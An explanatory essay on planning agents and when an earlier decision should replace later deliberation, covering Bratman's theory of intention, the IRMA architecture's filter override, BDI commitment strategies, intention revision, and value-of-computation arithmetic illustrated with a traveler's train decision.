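# Planning agents and the delegation of deliberation to an earlier self

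## What does it mean to let an earlier decision replace later deliberation?

A planning agent is one that can decide now what it will do later, and then do it when the time comes without reconsidering. People do this all day, and since the late 1980s computer scientists have designed artificial agents that work in a similar way. Philosophers of action, decision theorists and AI researchers have studied this ability, mostly under the headings of intention, planning and bounded rationality (the study of what it is rational to do with limited time, knowledge and computing power).

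A traveler has a meeting in another city on Thursday. On Monday evening she compares taking an early train, taking a later train that would leave little margin, and driving. She considers the fares, the sleep she would lose and how a delay would affect her day, and decides on the early train. On Thursday her alarm goes off, and she goes to the station and boards. She does not compare the train with the car again that morning.

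On Monday the traveler deliberated, which means she weighed competing options to settle what to do. Her deliberation ended in a future-directed decision, which is a decision made at one time (Monday, the time of decision) about what to do at a later time (Thursday, the time of action). From Monday evening on she has an intention: she is settled on an action, and being settled guides both her later conduct and her further planning. "Earlier self" and "later self" refer to the same woman on Monday and on Thursday. Delegation occurs when her later self acts on her earlier self's decision instead of deliberating afresh. She may still think hard on Thursday about which platform to use or whether to take an umbrella, but she doesn't repeat the comparison she made on Monday.

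### Bratman's planning theory

Much of this vocabulary comes from the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman, whose book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of larger, partial plans of action. He was arguing against a tradition that gave plans little role. In that tradition, when a person raises her arm to hail a cab, her intention consists only of her desire for a cab and her belief that raising her arm will get her one, related in the right way to her action.

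The approach has trouble explaining intentions about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. Donald Davidson, who gave the best-known version of the older account, came to see that it could not easily accommodate such "pure" intending, where there is as yet no action to explain. On Tuesday the traveler is likewise doing nothing about the train, yet something about her has changed since Monday morning. Bratman starts from cases like hers and asks what the change consists in.

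Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives reasons to doubt that her decision to take the train is just a desire to take it that is stronger than her other desires. He can, without being irrational, want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. But he would be open to criticism if he intended to do both while knowing this. Intentions have to be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, because people form them largely to coordinate what they do, and a plan that cannot succeed if the agent's beliefs are true does not help with that. Ordinary desires do not have to meet this requirement. People also sometimes settle on one of several options that they find equally attractive, and then the intention favors one option even though their desires and beliefs favor none.

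Not every belief about one's future is an intention, since the traveler may believe that she will be tired on Thursday without intending to be. But Gilbert Harman observed that someone who intends to do something also thinks, more or less, that she will do it, and some philosophers have tried to explain the demands on intentions as demands on the beliefs that come with them. Elijah Millgram, reviewing *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection of essays, reports the reply that people misread their own intentions. A person's beliefs can therefore be consistent while her planned course of action is incoherent, and we still count her as irrational.

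Philosophers still dispute whether intentions can be reduced to desires and beliefs. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, notes that some critics grant that no single desire is an intention but still hold that an intention is built out of several desires and beliefs. Cariani thinks this matters little to someone designing an artificial agent, because if intentions and mere desires do different jobs in the design, that is reason enough to keep them apart. The same seems true of delegation, where what matters is what the traveler's intention does between Monday and Thursday, whatever it is made of. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, objects more broadly that intentions have far too large a role in the theory of practical rationality and that actions should have the main role again.

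The plans Bratman has in mind are partial. By Monday night the traveler has settled on her train but has not thought about breakfast or how she will reach the station. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988), which turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent that later writers call IRMA, describes two kinds of gap. A plan may cover some stretches of time and leave others blank. It may also fix an end and leave the means open, as when someone decides to buy a book but puts off deciding which credit card to use. Agents leave these gaps because they don't know enough about the future for detailed plans to be worth the trouble. Leaving things open also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book.

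But the gaps in a plan have to be filled in time, and the earlier decision shapes the thinking that fills them. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives the example of a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Because he intends to take it, he has to decide how to get from his hotel to the airport, and decide early enough for the plan to succeed. Bratman calls this the demand for means-end coherence. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the demand for consistency rules it out before he has considered its merits. He then deliberates in the ordinary way between the remaining options, a cab and a bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

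The traveler's case has the same structure. Once she has decided on the early train, she must work out how to get to the station at that hour. If a friend proposes breakfast on Thursday, she can say no without weighing breakfast against the meeting. She now has a narrower question and fewer answers to consider.

### Stability, reconsideration and revision

None of this would help her if she reconsidered her choice of train every few hours. An intention therefore needs to be stable, which Bratman makes part of what an intention is. Once a person has settled on something, she is normally disposed to leave it settled unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and to some extent even then.

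The second half of that claim is the controversial one. Davidson had likened an intention about the future to an interim report, a judgment of what is desirable given what one now knows. On his view, one has no general reason to act on the intention if one turns out to be wrong about the situation, so Monday's decision lasts only as long as the reasons behind it. Bratman thinks this view leaves out real pressures to stick with a plan, including the fact that reopening a question takes time one could spend on something else.

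Whether news should make someone reconsider an intention depends on the news. If the railway cancels the early train, the traveler must think again, since she cannot rationally intend what she believes she cannot do. If she learns that the train has a quiet carriage, she has one more reason to take it and no need to reconsider. But suppose that on Wednesday a colleague who is driving the same way offers her a lift. Bratman gives similar examples, in which a man who has chosen the theater over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hears on the way that a string quartet is playing too. He can still go to the theater, but the news bears on whether he should, and it might change his mind if he stopped to consider it. Should he stop to consider it?

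An agent reconsiders when she reopens deliberation on a settled matter, and revises when she then changes the intention and any other plans that depend on it. Cariani insists on keeping the two apart, and gives the case of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favorite artist announces a concert near home. One question is when she should reconsider the trip. Another is how she should adjust the rest of her plans if she chooses the concert, since she now has a hotel room and train tickets she no longer wants. A good answer to one question may not help with the other. She may also reconsider and still go to New York as planned, in which case she has spent effort deliberating and revised nothing. People also drop plans without deliberating again, and Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, proposes a separate norm, plasticity, mainly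 for those cases.

### Two reasons for settling things early

One of Bratman's two reasons for forming intentions about the future, rather than waiting to decide, is that we are "not frictionless deliberators". Deliberation takes time and other resources, and there may be little of either at the moment of action. The traveler with a train to catch at six in the morning is badly placed to compare three routes. If she chose one on Monday evening, when she had the timetable in front of her and nothing pressing to do, she can rely on that decision in the morning. Bratman and colleagues add that the longer an agent deliberates, whether it is a person or a robot, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is deliberating from.

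Bratman's other answer is coordination. Once the traveler has decided, she can arrange a lunch near the meeting, and a colleague can promise to collect her when she arrives. They can do this only if they expect her to stick to her plan. Bratman points out that if I know you are slow to reconsider your decisions, I will be more willing to make plans with you and will make more effort to keep them. The same holds for one person's own plans over time. Someone who expects to drop a book project at the first excuse has little reason to make the sacrifices its early stages require.

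Plans often save thought and help people coordinate at the same time, and reopening a plan can require more thought and disrupt coordination, because many other arrangements may already depend on it. The two benefits are still distinct. An agent that could think instantly and effortlessly would not need to save thought, but its colleague would still need to know which train to meet. The main concern here is saving thought, and coordination is relevant where it affects how stable an intention should be.

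### What delegation is not

A person can get her later self to do something in several ways, but few of them are delegation. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero (2006) imagines a philosopher who decides today to spill some ink during tomorrow's lecture, to illustrate a point about intentional action. She could take a pill that will give her convulsions at the right moment, making her knock over the inkpot. She could hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink. Or she could rely on her decision alone, and spill the ink tomorrow because she decided to.

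Ferrero, borrowing a comparison from David Velleman, likens the pill to a lit fuse. Once the process starts, the later self plays no part in it. If the philosopher concluded overnight that the demonstration was a bad idea, changing her mind would not stop the process, and she would have to interfere with the mechanism. An ordinary decision, by contrast, lapses when the agent no longer stands by it.

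Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Many writers call this precommitment. Ferrero prefers to reserve that word for devices that leave the later self a choice but change her options, such as a drug that makes alcohol sickening, a retirement account with penalties for early withdrawal, or the hired killer. On either usage, the device is meant to secure the action even if the later self would otherwise do something else. It does so by adding a penalty or removing an option, which was not part of the original reasons for acting. If the traveler had bought an expensive nonrefundable ticket to force her own hand, she might board on Thursday because of the money. In delegation, she boards because she has decided to, even though she could still take her car.

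Habit is harder to separate from delegation. A commuter who takes the same train every morning also boards without comparing options, but he need never have decided anything about this Thursday. The traveler, when she boards, is carrying out a decision she reached by weighing particular options. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, quote Bratman's remark that following through with a plan is not like following through with one's tennis swing, because the planner normally keeps rational control over what she does when the time comes. Yet habit has a place in delegation too. Bratman holds that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, and that those who did so regularly would get hopelessly tangled up. Whether a question stays closed or is reopened depends mostly on habit and a trained sense of what counts as a problem. So although the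 traveler takes this train because of her decision, habit may well explain why she doesn't reconsider it.

### The dilemma

Without ropes, fuses or penalties, it is puzzling how a decision can bind the person who made it. Ferrero recalls a gambler described by Sartre, who has resolved to give up gambling and then meets with another chance to play. He discovers that the resolution is now only the memory of an idea and that nothing prevents him from gambling. Ferrero thinks the gambler's trouble is that merely remembering a past decision does not bind him now, rather than that he is weak-willed. Ferrero adds that even if a decision could keep its force over time, the person who made it could apparently revoke it at will, as easily as they made it.

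One might reply that a decision guides the agent without binding her. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010), Ferrero says that when the time comes, the only rational consideration that normally guides the agent is her past decision, yet she is still in rational control of what she does. These claims are not easy to reconcile. Nefsky and Tenenbaum illustrate the difficulty with someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch. If she simply orders it at noon, she can look like an automaton carrying out her earlier self's commands. But if she always insists on judging the matter again, she seems unable to decide anything in advance.

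They themselves see no puzzle here, because the person who orders the burrito at noon is the same person who decided on it at breakfast, and so she acts on her own freely formed intention. That is a fair answer to the complaint about taking orders from someone else, but it doesn't show that she is rational to go ahead without checking, since people can make mistakes on their own behalf as easily as on another's. It also isn't enough that the decision was a good one when she made it. Livingston (1993), in *Le dilemme de Bratman*, reads Bratman as requiring two assessments of an agent, one of her forming the intention and another of her keeping it or giving it up.

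The traveler is on the platform on Thursday morning, and she made no mistake in her decision on Monday. If she would choose the early train again on comparing the options, Monday's decision seems unnecessary, since her reasons for taking the train would have led her to take it anyway. If she would choose the car, then in boarding the train she does something she would reject if she thought about it. It seems irrational to do that merely because she once decided to, and Millgram calls someone who does so a "plan-worshipper". She cannot be certain which case she is in unless she makes the comparison she was hoping to avoid.

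## How do a planning agent's intentions limit what it thinks about?

The traveler could avoid making a fresh comparison every time by using a quick, rough test for when to make one and accepting that the test would sometimes be wrong. IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), the 1988 agent design by Bratman and colleagues, contains such a test. The design is a block diagram with an explanation rather than a working program, and it specifies which parts a planning agent needs and what each part passes to the others.

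Bratman and colleagues wanted to combine two kinds of work that researchers had mostly kept apart. AI researchers had written programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal. These programs usually finished the plan before the agent acted, on the assumption that the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theorists studied how to choose among a given set of options, but not how the agent comes up with the options. An agent in a changing world needs to find possible plans and choose among them before its information goes out of date.

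### The parts of the design

An IRMA agent has separate stores for its beliefs, desires, recipes, and intentions. The recipes, held in a plan library, describe the actions that bring about a given result under given conditions. The intentions are structured into the plans that the agent has adopted. A repair robot may have several recipes for fixing a terminal without intending to use any of them.

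Options come from two sources. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill gaps in the agent's plans. If the agent has decided to read a certain book today, the reasoner might propose borrowing it from the library or buying it at the bookstore. The opportunity analyzer responds to changes in the agent's surroundings. It may propose something that serves none of the agent's plans, such as a way to satisfy some other desire or avoid an unexpected threat.

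Every option then goes through a filtering process, in which two components run in parallel. The compatibility filter checks whether the agent could carry out the option together with its existing plans. A compatible option goes on to deliberation, where the agent weighs it against any others that got through. An incompatible option normally goes no further. Meanwhile, the filter override checks the option against a list of conditions the agent is sensitive to. If an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, it goes to deliberation anyway, and the agent reconsiders the intention it conflicts with. Whatever the agent settles on becomes an intention and joins its plans, which lead to action and to new gaps for the means-end reasoner to fill.

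Cariani assumes, for definiteness, that the agent deliberates by calculating something like the expected value of each option, but the filter would play the same role if the agent used another method.

### One option from start to finish

The paper's main example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of Rosie's several tasks for the day is to fix the video display on a terminal. Its intention has a gap because it has not settled how to fix the display. Rosie believes that cathode-ray tubes, the picture tubes in monitors of the time, burn out regularly, and it assumes that this one has. Through means-end reasoning, it forms an intention to replace the tube, and it takes a new one along.

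When Rosie arrives, it finds that the contrast on the terminal is off. The opportunity analyzer proposes a new option, turning up the contrast. That option is incompatible with Rosie's intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the compatibility filter blocks it. But suppose tubes are very expensive, so the designer has set the override to fire whenever Rosie finds an alternative to replacing one. The override then fires, and Rosie deliberates about the option despite the filter.

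Rosie now compares turning up the contrast with replacing the tube and finds that turning up the contrast is much cheaper. It drops its intention to replace the tube, forms an intention to turn up the contrast, and does so. It keeps its intention to fix the display throughout, because the override led it to reconsider only how to fix it.

An agent's plans exclude most options before it deliberates about them. While Rosie is working on the display, for example, it doesn't have to weigh every other job in the building against this one. This saves effort only if the compatibility filter is quick, and Bratman and colleagues suggest making it quick by making it crude. It could check only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. An efficient algorithm for reasoning about time intervals can do this in an important class of cases. Such a filter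 may be "leaky", letting some incompatible options through, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones. A filter that compared only times wouldn't detect the conflict between spending all one's cash at lunch and paying cash for a book at three o'clock.

### When reconsidering pays

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers its override, and bold when such an option doesn't. The terms apply primarily to single occasions, but they can also describe an agent that usually behaves that way. Whether caution or boldness is better depends on what deliberation would lead to. The agent might keep its plan, or it might change the plan for an improvement that may or may not be worth the time spent deliberating. The paper sorts cases by these outcomes and gives a version of Rosie's visit for each.

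| Does the override fire? | Does, or would, deliberation change the plan? | Is the change worth the deliberation? | What Rosie finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The contrast is off | Useful thought |
| Yes | Yes | No | The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better, but comparing the two is complicated | Wasted thought |
| Yes | No | No change | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon, so replacement is better | Wasted thought |
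| No | No | No change | There is a spare tube of another kind, and it is worse than Rosie's | Thought saved |
| No | Yes | Yes | The spare tube is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Better option missed |
| No | Yes | No | The spare tube is slightly better, but comparing the two would keep Rosie from important work | Thought saved |

Compatible options are not in the table, because they go to deliberation whether or not the override fires.

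Thought can be wasted even when it leads to an improvement. When Rosie works out that repairing the old tube is slightly better than replacing it, Rosie makes the right choice between the two. But putting in the new tube straight away and going on to the next task would have been better overall.

The case in which the spare tube is slightly better but comparing the tubes would disrupt important work bears directly on the traveler's dilemma. Rosie knows about the spare tube and would choose it on reflection, yet installs the one it brought. Bratman and colleagues accept that this is suboptimal in a way, but they don't think it counts against a well-designed agent, since deliberating and switching would together have been worse than carrying on. So an agent can do something it would reject if it thought about it, and be right not to think about it, although the dilemma made this seem unreasonable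 in every case. The example doesn't show how the agent could tell, at the time, whether it was in this case or one where a quick comparison would have been worthwhile.

An agent often can't tell in advance whether reconsidering its plan will be worthwhile, because the same observation can come before a valuable change of plan on one occasion and a pointless comparison on another. The override has to respond to such observations, so even a well-designed agent will sometimes reconsider needlessly and sometimes miss a better option. If tubes are very expensive, it may be a good strategy for Rosie to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one. This saves a tube when the contrast is off, but it also makes Rosie stop to think about repairing a tube that is too old to be worth repairing. If the designer made the override harder to trigger, Rosie would miss some worthwhile alternatives.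 If the tubes hardly differ from one another, it may be a good strategy to ignore any spare that turns up, but Rosie will then occasionally pass over one that it could easily have seen was better. A designer can choose which mistake the agent will make more often, and should consider how much harm each one does, but cannot get rid of both.

Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities. But the agent will notice fruitless deliberation much more readily than missed opportunities. If Rosie deliberates and keeps its plan, it has a record of the time it spent, but if it ignores a better tube, it makes no comparison and so may never learn that the tube was better. Bratman and colleagues leave it to the designer or some other observer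 to work out what deliberation would have led to. An agent that learned only from the mistakes it noticed would probably become too bold.

### Two constraints on the override

The override has to cost much less than deliberation, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that filtering an option, including the check for an override, costs *f* on average, that deliberating about it costs *d*, and that a share *p* of all options gets through to deliberation. An agent with a filter spends *f* + *pd* per option, and an agent that deliberates about everything spends *d*. The filter saves effort only if

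*f* < (1 − *p*)*d*.

If half of the options get through, filtering must cost less than half as much as deliberation for the agent to gain anything. The filter will also block some options that would have been worth adopting. If the agent loses *m* per option in this way, on average and in the same units, the condition becomes

*f* < (1 − *p*)*d* − *m*.

The more options the filter lets through, and the more good ones the agent misses, the less effort the filter must take to be worth using. As Cariani points out, if the check took as much effort as deliberation, the agent could just deliberate from scratch about all its options all the time.

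It also follows that an agent doesn't need a filter if *d* is close to zero, because there is nothing to save. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who tested the design in simulations, wrote that separate filtering may be redundant where deliberation is extremely simple. Cariani argues that expecting faster computers to make the design obsolete takes too narrow a view of what a planning agent has to do. Planning includes choosing when to change the subject in a conversation and deciding how to finish a half-written script, and an agent can't count on computing power alone to make deliberation easy in either case.

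The other constraint is that the override must be an imperfect predictor of what the agent would decide. If it were perfect, it would fire only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, so the agent would have no reason to deliberate once it fired. Bratman and colleagues observe that one might as well design such an agent to adopt the new option immediately. Cariani adds that perfect prediction would not be bad in itself, but it would make a separate, more computationally demanding deliberation module unnecessary.

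Cariani's conclusion is a little too broad, because the override deals only with options that conflict with the agent's plans. Someone choosing between a cab and a bus to the airport, both of which fit her plans, would still have to compare them even if her override were perfect. For incompatible options, though, the argument seems right. An override that took little effort and was always right would replace deliberation, while one that was always right but took as much effort as deliberation would save no effort. If an agent needs both an override and deliberation, its override must therefore take little effort and sometimes be wrong. The traveler can't expect to learn from a quick check whether she would choose the car. At best, she can learn that nothing has happened that would usually make the question worth asking.

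### Commitment in related systems

IRMA belongs to a family of belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs. According to *Planning Agents*, the first to be implemented was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. Like IRMA, PRS acts on plans that still have gaps in them. Georgeff later worked with Anand Rao on the theory behind such systems, and their paper *BDI Agents* (1995) explains the need for intentions with the example of air traffic management. A program has to work out a landing sequence and give pilots instructions, and the wind may change while it is calculating or while the aircraft are following its instructions. A program that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, which takes time it could spend acting. An ordinary computer program would run to the end without checking whether its course of action still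 made sense. Rao and Georgeff want something in between, and they assume that the system can detect potentially significant changes instantly, which in effect means assuming that the first constraint on the override has already been met.

In Rao and Georgeff's (1991) *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a commitment has a condition that the agent is committed to maintaining and a termination condition under which it gives the commitment up. Types of agent differ in their termination conditions. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, while an open-minded agent also drops them because of changes in its desires. Rao and Georgeff don't claim that one strategy is right for every agent. They can vary the strategy freely because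 they treat intentions as basic elements alongside beliefs and goals. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had instead defined intentions in terms of beliefs and goals, and in their theory a "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can. These strategies help an agent decide when a plan has failed or no longer serves its purpose, but they are less help when a better option appears. Suppose a traveler plans to take a train to a meeting and a colleague offers her a lift. The train is still running and she still wants to get to the meeting. Even an open-minded agent would have no reason to drop the plan unless the offer also changed what it wanted.

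### What else must change when an intention falls

When an agent drops an intention, it may also have to give up other things that depended on it. The traveler has arranged for a colleague to collect her at the station, and if she accepts the lift, that arrangement no longer makes sense. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) develops a logic for such cases. It represents an intention as an action paired with a time, and divides an agent's beliefs into strong and weak ones. Strong beliefs concern what is possible whatever the agent plans to do. Weak beliefs are what follows if we also assume that the agent will do what it intends. The traveler's belief that the early train runs on Thursdays is strong, but her belief that she will be at the station on Thursday is weak, and she must give it up if her plan changes. In this logic, an agent's beliefs and intentions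 are coherent if its strong beliefs do not rule out carrying out all its intended actions together. The agent need not believe that the preconditions for these actions hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they fail. A person can therefore plan a dinner before she knows whether her friends are coming, and has to drop the plan only if she learns that they are not.

When new information arrives, the agent revises its strong beliefs first, without considering its intentions. Otherwise it could come to believe that it has enough money because it intends to go shopping. It then revises its intentions according to five rules, or postulates. The result must be coherent. The agent must include a newly adopted intention that is feasible on its own, even if this means dropping every older one. If it can add the new intention to the others, it must do so and change nothing else. It may not introduce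 any further intentions, and it may not discard an older one that it could coherently have kept.

Van Zee and colleagues illustrate the postulates with a household robot, Bobby, which intends to buy food and then cook. Bobby then adopts an intention to buy cleaning equipment at the time when it was going to cook. It must drop cooking because it can do only one thing at a time. It must also drop buying food, even though there is time for it, because it believes it can afford only one of the purchases. Its strong beliefs haven't changed, but it no longer expects to have food in the house. If Bobby had invited guests because it was planning to cook dinner, that plan would be at risk too.

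The postulates do not always determine which intentions survive. Suppose Bobby plans to buy food and equipment, then learns that it can't afford both. Either purchase alone would be coherent, so van Zee and colleagues need a further rule to choose between them. In the version they work out in detail, the agent keeps whichever intention comes sooner, so Bobby buys the food. This rule is simple to compute, but it could make an agent give up something important next week to do something trivial tomorrow. Coherence is also a weak requirement. If Bobby could afford both purchases by robbing a bank in between, its intentions would count as coherent unless its beliefs ruled out the robbery.

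Van Zee and colleagues assume that the agent has already decided to accept new information or a new intention, so their postulates specify how it should revise its plans but not when it should reconsider them.

### The missing rule

IRMA has a place for deciding when to override the compatibility filter, but no rule for making that decision. Bratman and colleagues end with a list of procedures that someone still has to design, including the override. They require it to be neither too cautious nor too bold, but don't specify the conditions that should trigger it. Rosie's designer could rely on knowing what tubes cost, but a planning agent that handles many kinds of task can't have a separate rule for every object it might come across.

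Later researchers often avoided the problem. Cariani notes that Michael Wooldridge's textbook account of BDI agents explicitly leaves the override out. Pollack and Ringuette wrote down a rule, but for Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes. An obvious way to generalize it, letting the override fire whenever a new option is sufficiently better than the current plan, all things considered, would require the agent to do most of its deliberating about the option just to find out whether the override should fire. Cariani proposes that the agent compare only particular features it already knows, such as price or distance. Other researchers propose that it estimate the value of computation, which is the improvement it can expect from further thinking minus what it loses by spending time on that thinking. Under Cariani's proposal, the traveler might deliberate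 about the offer of a lift just because it would save her the fare. An estimate of the value of computation would also have to take into account how long the comparison would take her and how likely it was to change her mind.

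## When is thinking again worth its cost?

Thinking takes time and effort, and it benefits an agent only if the agent ends up doing something better than it would otherwise have done. The value of computation is a single figure that combines this benefit with the time and effort used. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s on the value of information, which is how much a piece of information improves a decision on average. In 1968 James Matheson noted that choosing what to think about could be treated as a decision of the same kind. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and other papers, and used it to control how an Othello program searched through possible moves.

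Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, states the idea for an agent that has only two options, to think or to act. The agent has a default, δ, which is what it will do without further thought. It could instead go through some process of deliberation, π, and act on the result. Then

Value of computation = [U(π) − U(δ)] − C(π),

where U is expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and C is the cost of deliberating. The agent should think if the result is greater than zero. If it already has a plan, its default is to carry out the plan.

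To estimate the part in brackets, it helps to separate two cases. If deliberation would lead the agent back to its plan, it does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. If deliberation would reverse the decision, the agent gains the difference between the new option and the old one. Let *p* be the chance of a reversal, *G* the average gain from a reversal, and *c* the cost of deliberating. The part in brackets is then *pG* + (1 − *p*) × 0, so the value of computation is *pG* − *c*. The agent should reconsider when

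*pG* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*G*.

*G* has to allow for the drawbacks of switching, such as having to buy a new ticket or apologize to the colleague who was going to meet the train. Some reversals are mistakes, and these also lower the average. If someone is so tired that her second thoughts are no better than her first, *G* may be zero or less, and she shouldn't reconsider even if she has plenty of time.

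### The traveler's costs

Suppose that comparing the train with the car costs the traveler 1 on Monday evening but 4 early on Thursday, when she is half asleep and short of time. There is a chance of 0.1 that by Thursday the train has become the wrong choice, and keeping a wrong choice costs her 20. Suppose also that whenever she thinks about it, she correctly identifies the best option at that moment, and that on Thursday she can still switch. She could follow any of three policies:

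- If she decides on Monday and never reconsiders, her expected cost is 1 + (0.1 × 20) = 3.
- If she postpones all thought to Thursday, it is 4.
- If she decides on Monday and always rethinks on Thursday, it is 1 + 4 = 5.

Always rethinking is the worst policy because she deliberates twice and acts only on the second deliberation. Leaving coordination aside, she might as well not have thought about it on Monday.

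Once she has decided, rethinking is worthwhile when 20*p* > 4, so the break-even chance is 0.2. Her actual chance is 0.1, so rethinking would save her 2 on average but lose her 4, for a net value of −2. This helps with her dilemma on the platform. She still can't tell whether she would choose the car if she thought about it, but she only needs the chance to be below 0.2.

She can do better with a cheap cue, such as an alert on her phone about trouble on the line. Suppose the alert goes off in 80% of the cases in which the train has become the wrong choice and in 10% of the cases in which it is still right, and that she rethinks only if it goes off. There are then two ways for her to get an alert:

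- The train is wrong and the alert goes off: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
- The train is right and the alert goes off anyway: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

She therefore rethinks with probability 0.17, at an expected cost of 0.17 × 4 = 0.68. The probability that the train is wrong and she gets no alert is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. With the 1 she spent on Monday, the total is 2.08 plus the cost of the cue. Never reconsidering costs 3, so the cue is worth having if it costs less than 0.92.

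More than half of the alerts are false alarms, but she is right to rethink after every one. When the alert goes off, the chance that the train is wrong rises to 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47, which is well above the break-even chance of 0.2. When it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.02/0.83, or about 0.02. The alert is useful because these two figures are on opposite sides of 0.2. If both were below 0.2, she would board whether or not it went off, so the alert would be useless to her.

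### When delegation loses

Each row of the table changes one of the traveler's numbers and leaves the others unchanged. The figures are expected costs, excluding the cost of the cue.

| What changes | Decide, never rethink | Decide, rethink on a cue | Postpone | Decide, always rethink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.08 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of a wrong choice is 0.18 | 4.6 | 2.62 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of a wrong choice is 0.4 | 9 | 4.12 | 4 | 5 |
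| A wrong choice costs 50 | 6 | 2.68 | 4 | 5 |
| Thinking on Thursday costs 1 | 3 | 1.57 | 1 | 2 |

If she has no cue, postponing is better than deciding early when 1 + 20*p* is more than 4, which means *p* is above 0.15. Rethinking an early decision is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.2. If *p* is 0.18, for example, she should have waited until Thursday to decide. But if she decided on Monday, the 1 is already lost. Keeping her decision now has an expected loss of 0.18 × 20 = 3.6, compared with 4 for rethinking, so she should get on the train. Forming an intention can therefore be a mistake even when keeping it is right, which is a good reason to assess the two separately, as Livingston says Bratman requires.

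With a cue, delegation remains worthwhile under much more uncertainty. Her expected cost is then 1.4 + 6.8*p*, which stays below 4 until *p* reaches about 0.38. The cue also makes delegation less sensitive to higher stakes. If a wrong choice costs 50, never reconsidering is a bad policy, but the cue still catches most of the wrong choices, and rethinking on a cue still has the lowest expected cost.

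A low cost of thinking on Thursday is a bigger threat to delegation. If it costs 1, the same as on Monday, she should wait, because she will then have the latest information and need to think only once. Deciding early is better only if thinking on Thursday costs more than 3 without a cue, or more than about 1.7 with a free one. These figures leave out coordination, which might be reason enough to decide on Monday.

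They are also based on the assumption that rethinking takes as much effort as thinking for the first time, but it may take less if she remembers why she chose the train. Suppose she only has to check whether her reasons still hold, and the effort of doing so on Thursday is 1.5. Deciding on Monday and always checking on Thursday then brings the total to 2.5, which is lower than the total for never reconsidering or for postponing. Reconsidering is therefore worthwhile more often for an agent that remembers its reasons than for one that remembers only its decision.

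### Reconsideration as metareasoning

The traveler needs rough estimates of *p*, *G* and *c* to use the rule. A designer can provide them for a robot that does one job, but a more general agent would have to estimate them itself. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge used Russell and Wefald's model to let a BDI agent choose at run time how readily to reconsider. In *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning*, a 2015 workshop paper, van Zee and Icard treated the question of when to reconsider as a choice between thinking and acting.

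Van Zee and Icard's agent operates in a Markov decision process, a model that specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities and rewards that follow from each action. The agent can use this model to calculate a policy, which tells it the best action in every state. But the model changes over time, so a policy may stop being the best one. At each point the agent can either act on its current policy or stop and calculate a new one, and it must learn when to do each, given how its environment behaves. Van Zee and Icard simplified the environment to a version of Tileworld in which the agent fills a hole just by reaching it.

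An old policy in this setup corresponds to Monday's decision, and the agent delegates to its earlier self when it acts on that policy without recalculating. It doesn't need a separate filter, since its intentions are more stable the more reluctant it is to choose thinking over acting. Icard reports that in toy environments like this one, even very simple strategies for reconsidering can be optimal. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to give an agent a crude test, although these environments contain little that such a test could miss.

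### The regress

Deciding whether to deliberate seems to require deliberation too, which takes time and energy of its own. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, illustrates the problem with examples such as a Mars rover that has to decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. The rover can usually find a better plan by thinking longer, but thinking drains its power, and the storm may damage it before it finishes. At each step it can either act on its current plan or run its planning program a little longer. The value of computation is the difference that planning longer, instead of acting now, makes to the rover's expected costs over the rest of the task.

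Lin and colleagues prove that solving this problem exactly is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem, which means roughly that the extra time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But they conclude that exact metareasoning is still impractical. To know what more thinking is worth, the rover has to know what its planning program would produce, and it may have to run the program to the end to find out, doing all the thinking it was deciding whether to do. Metareasoning also takes appreciable time, so the rover has to divide its time between metareasoning and planning. Deciding how to divide it is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.

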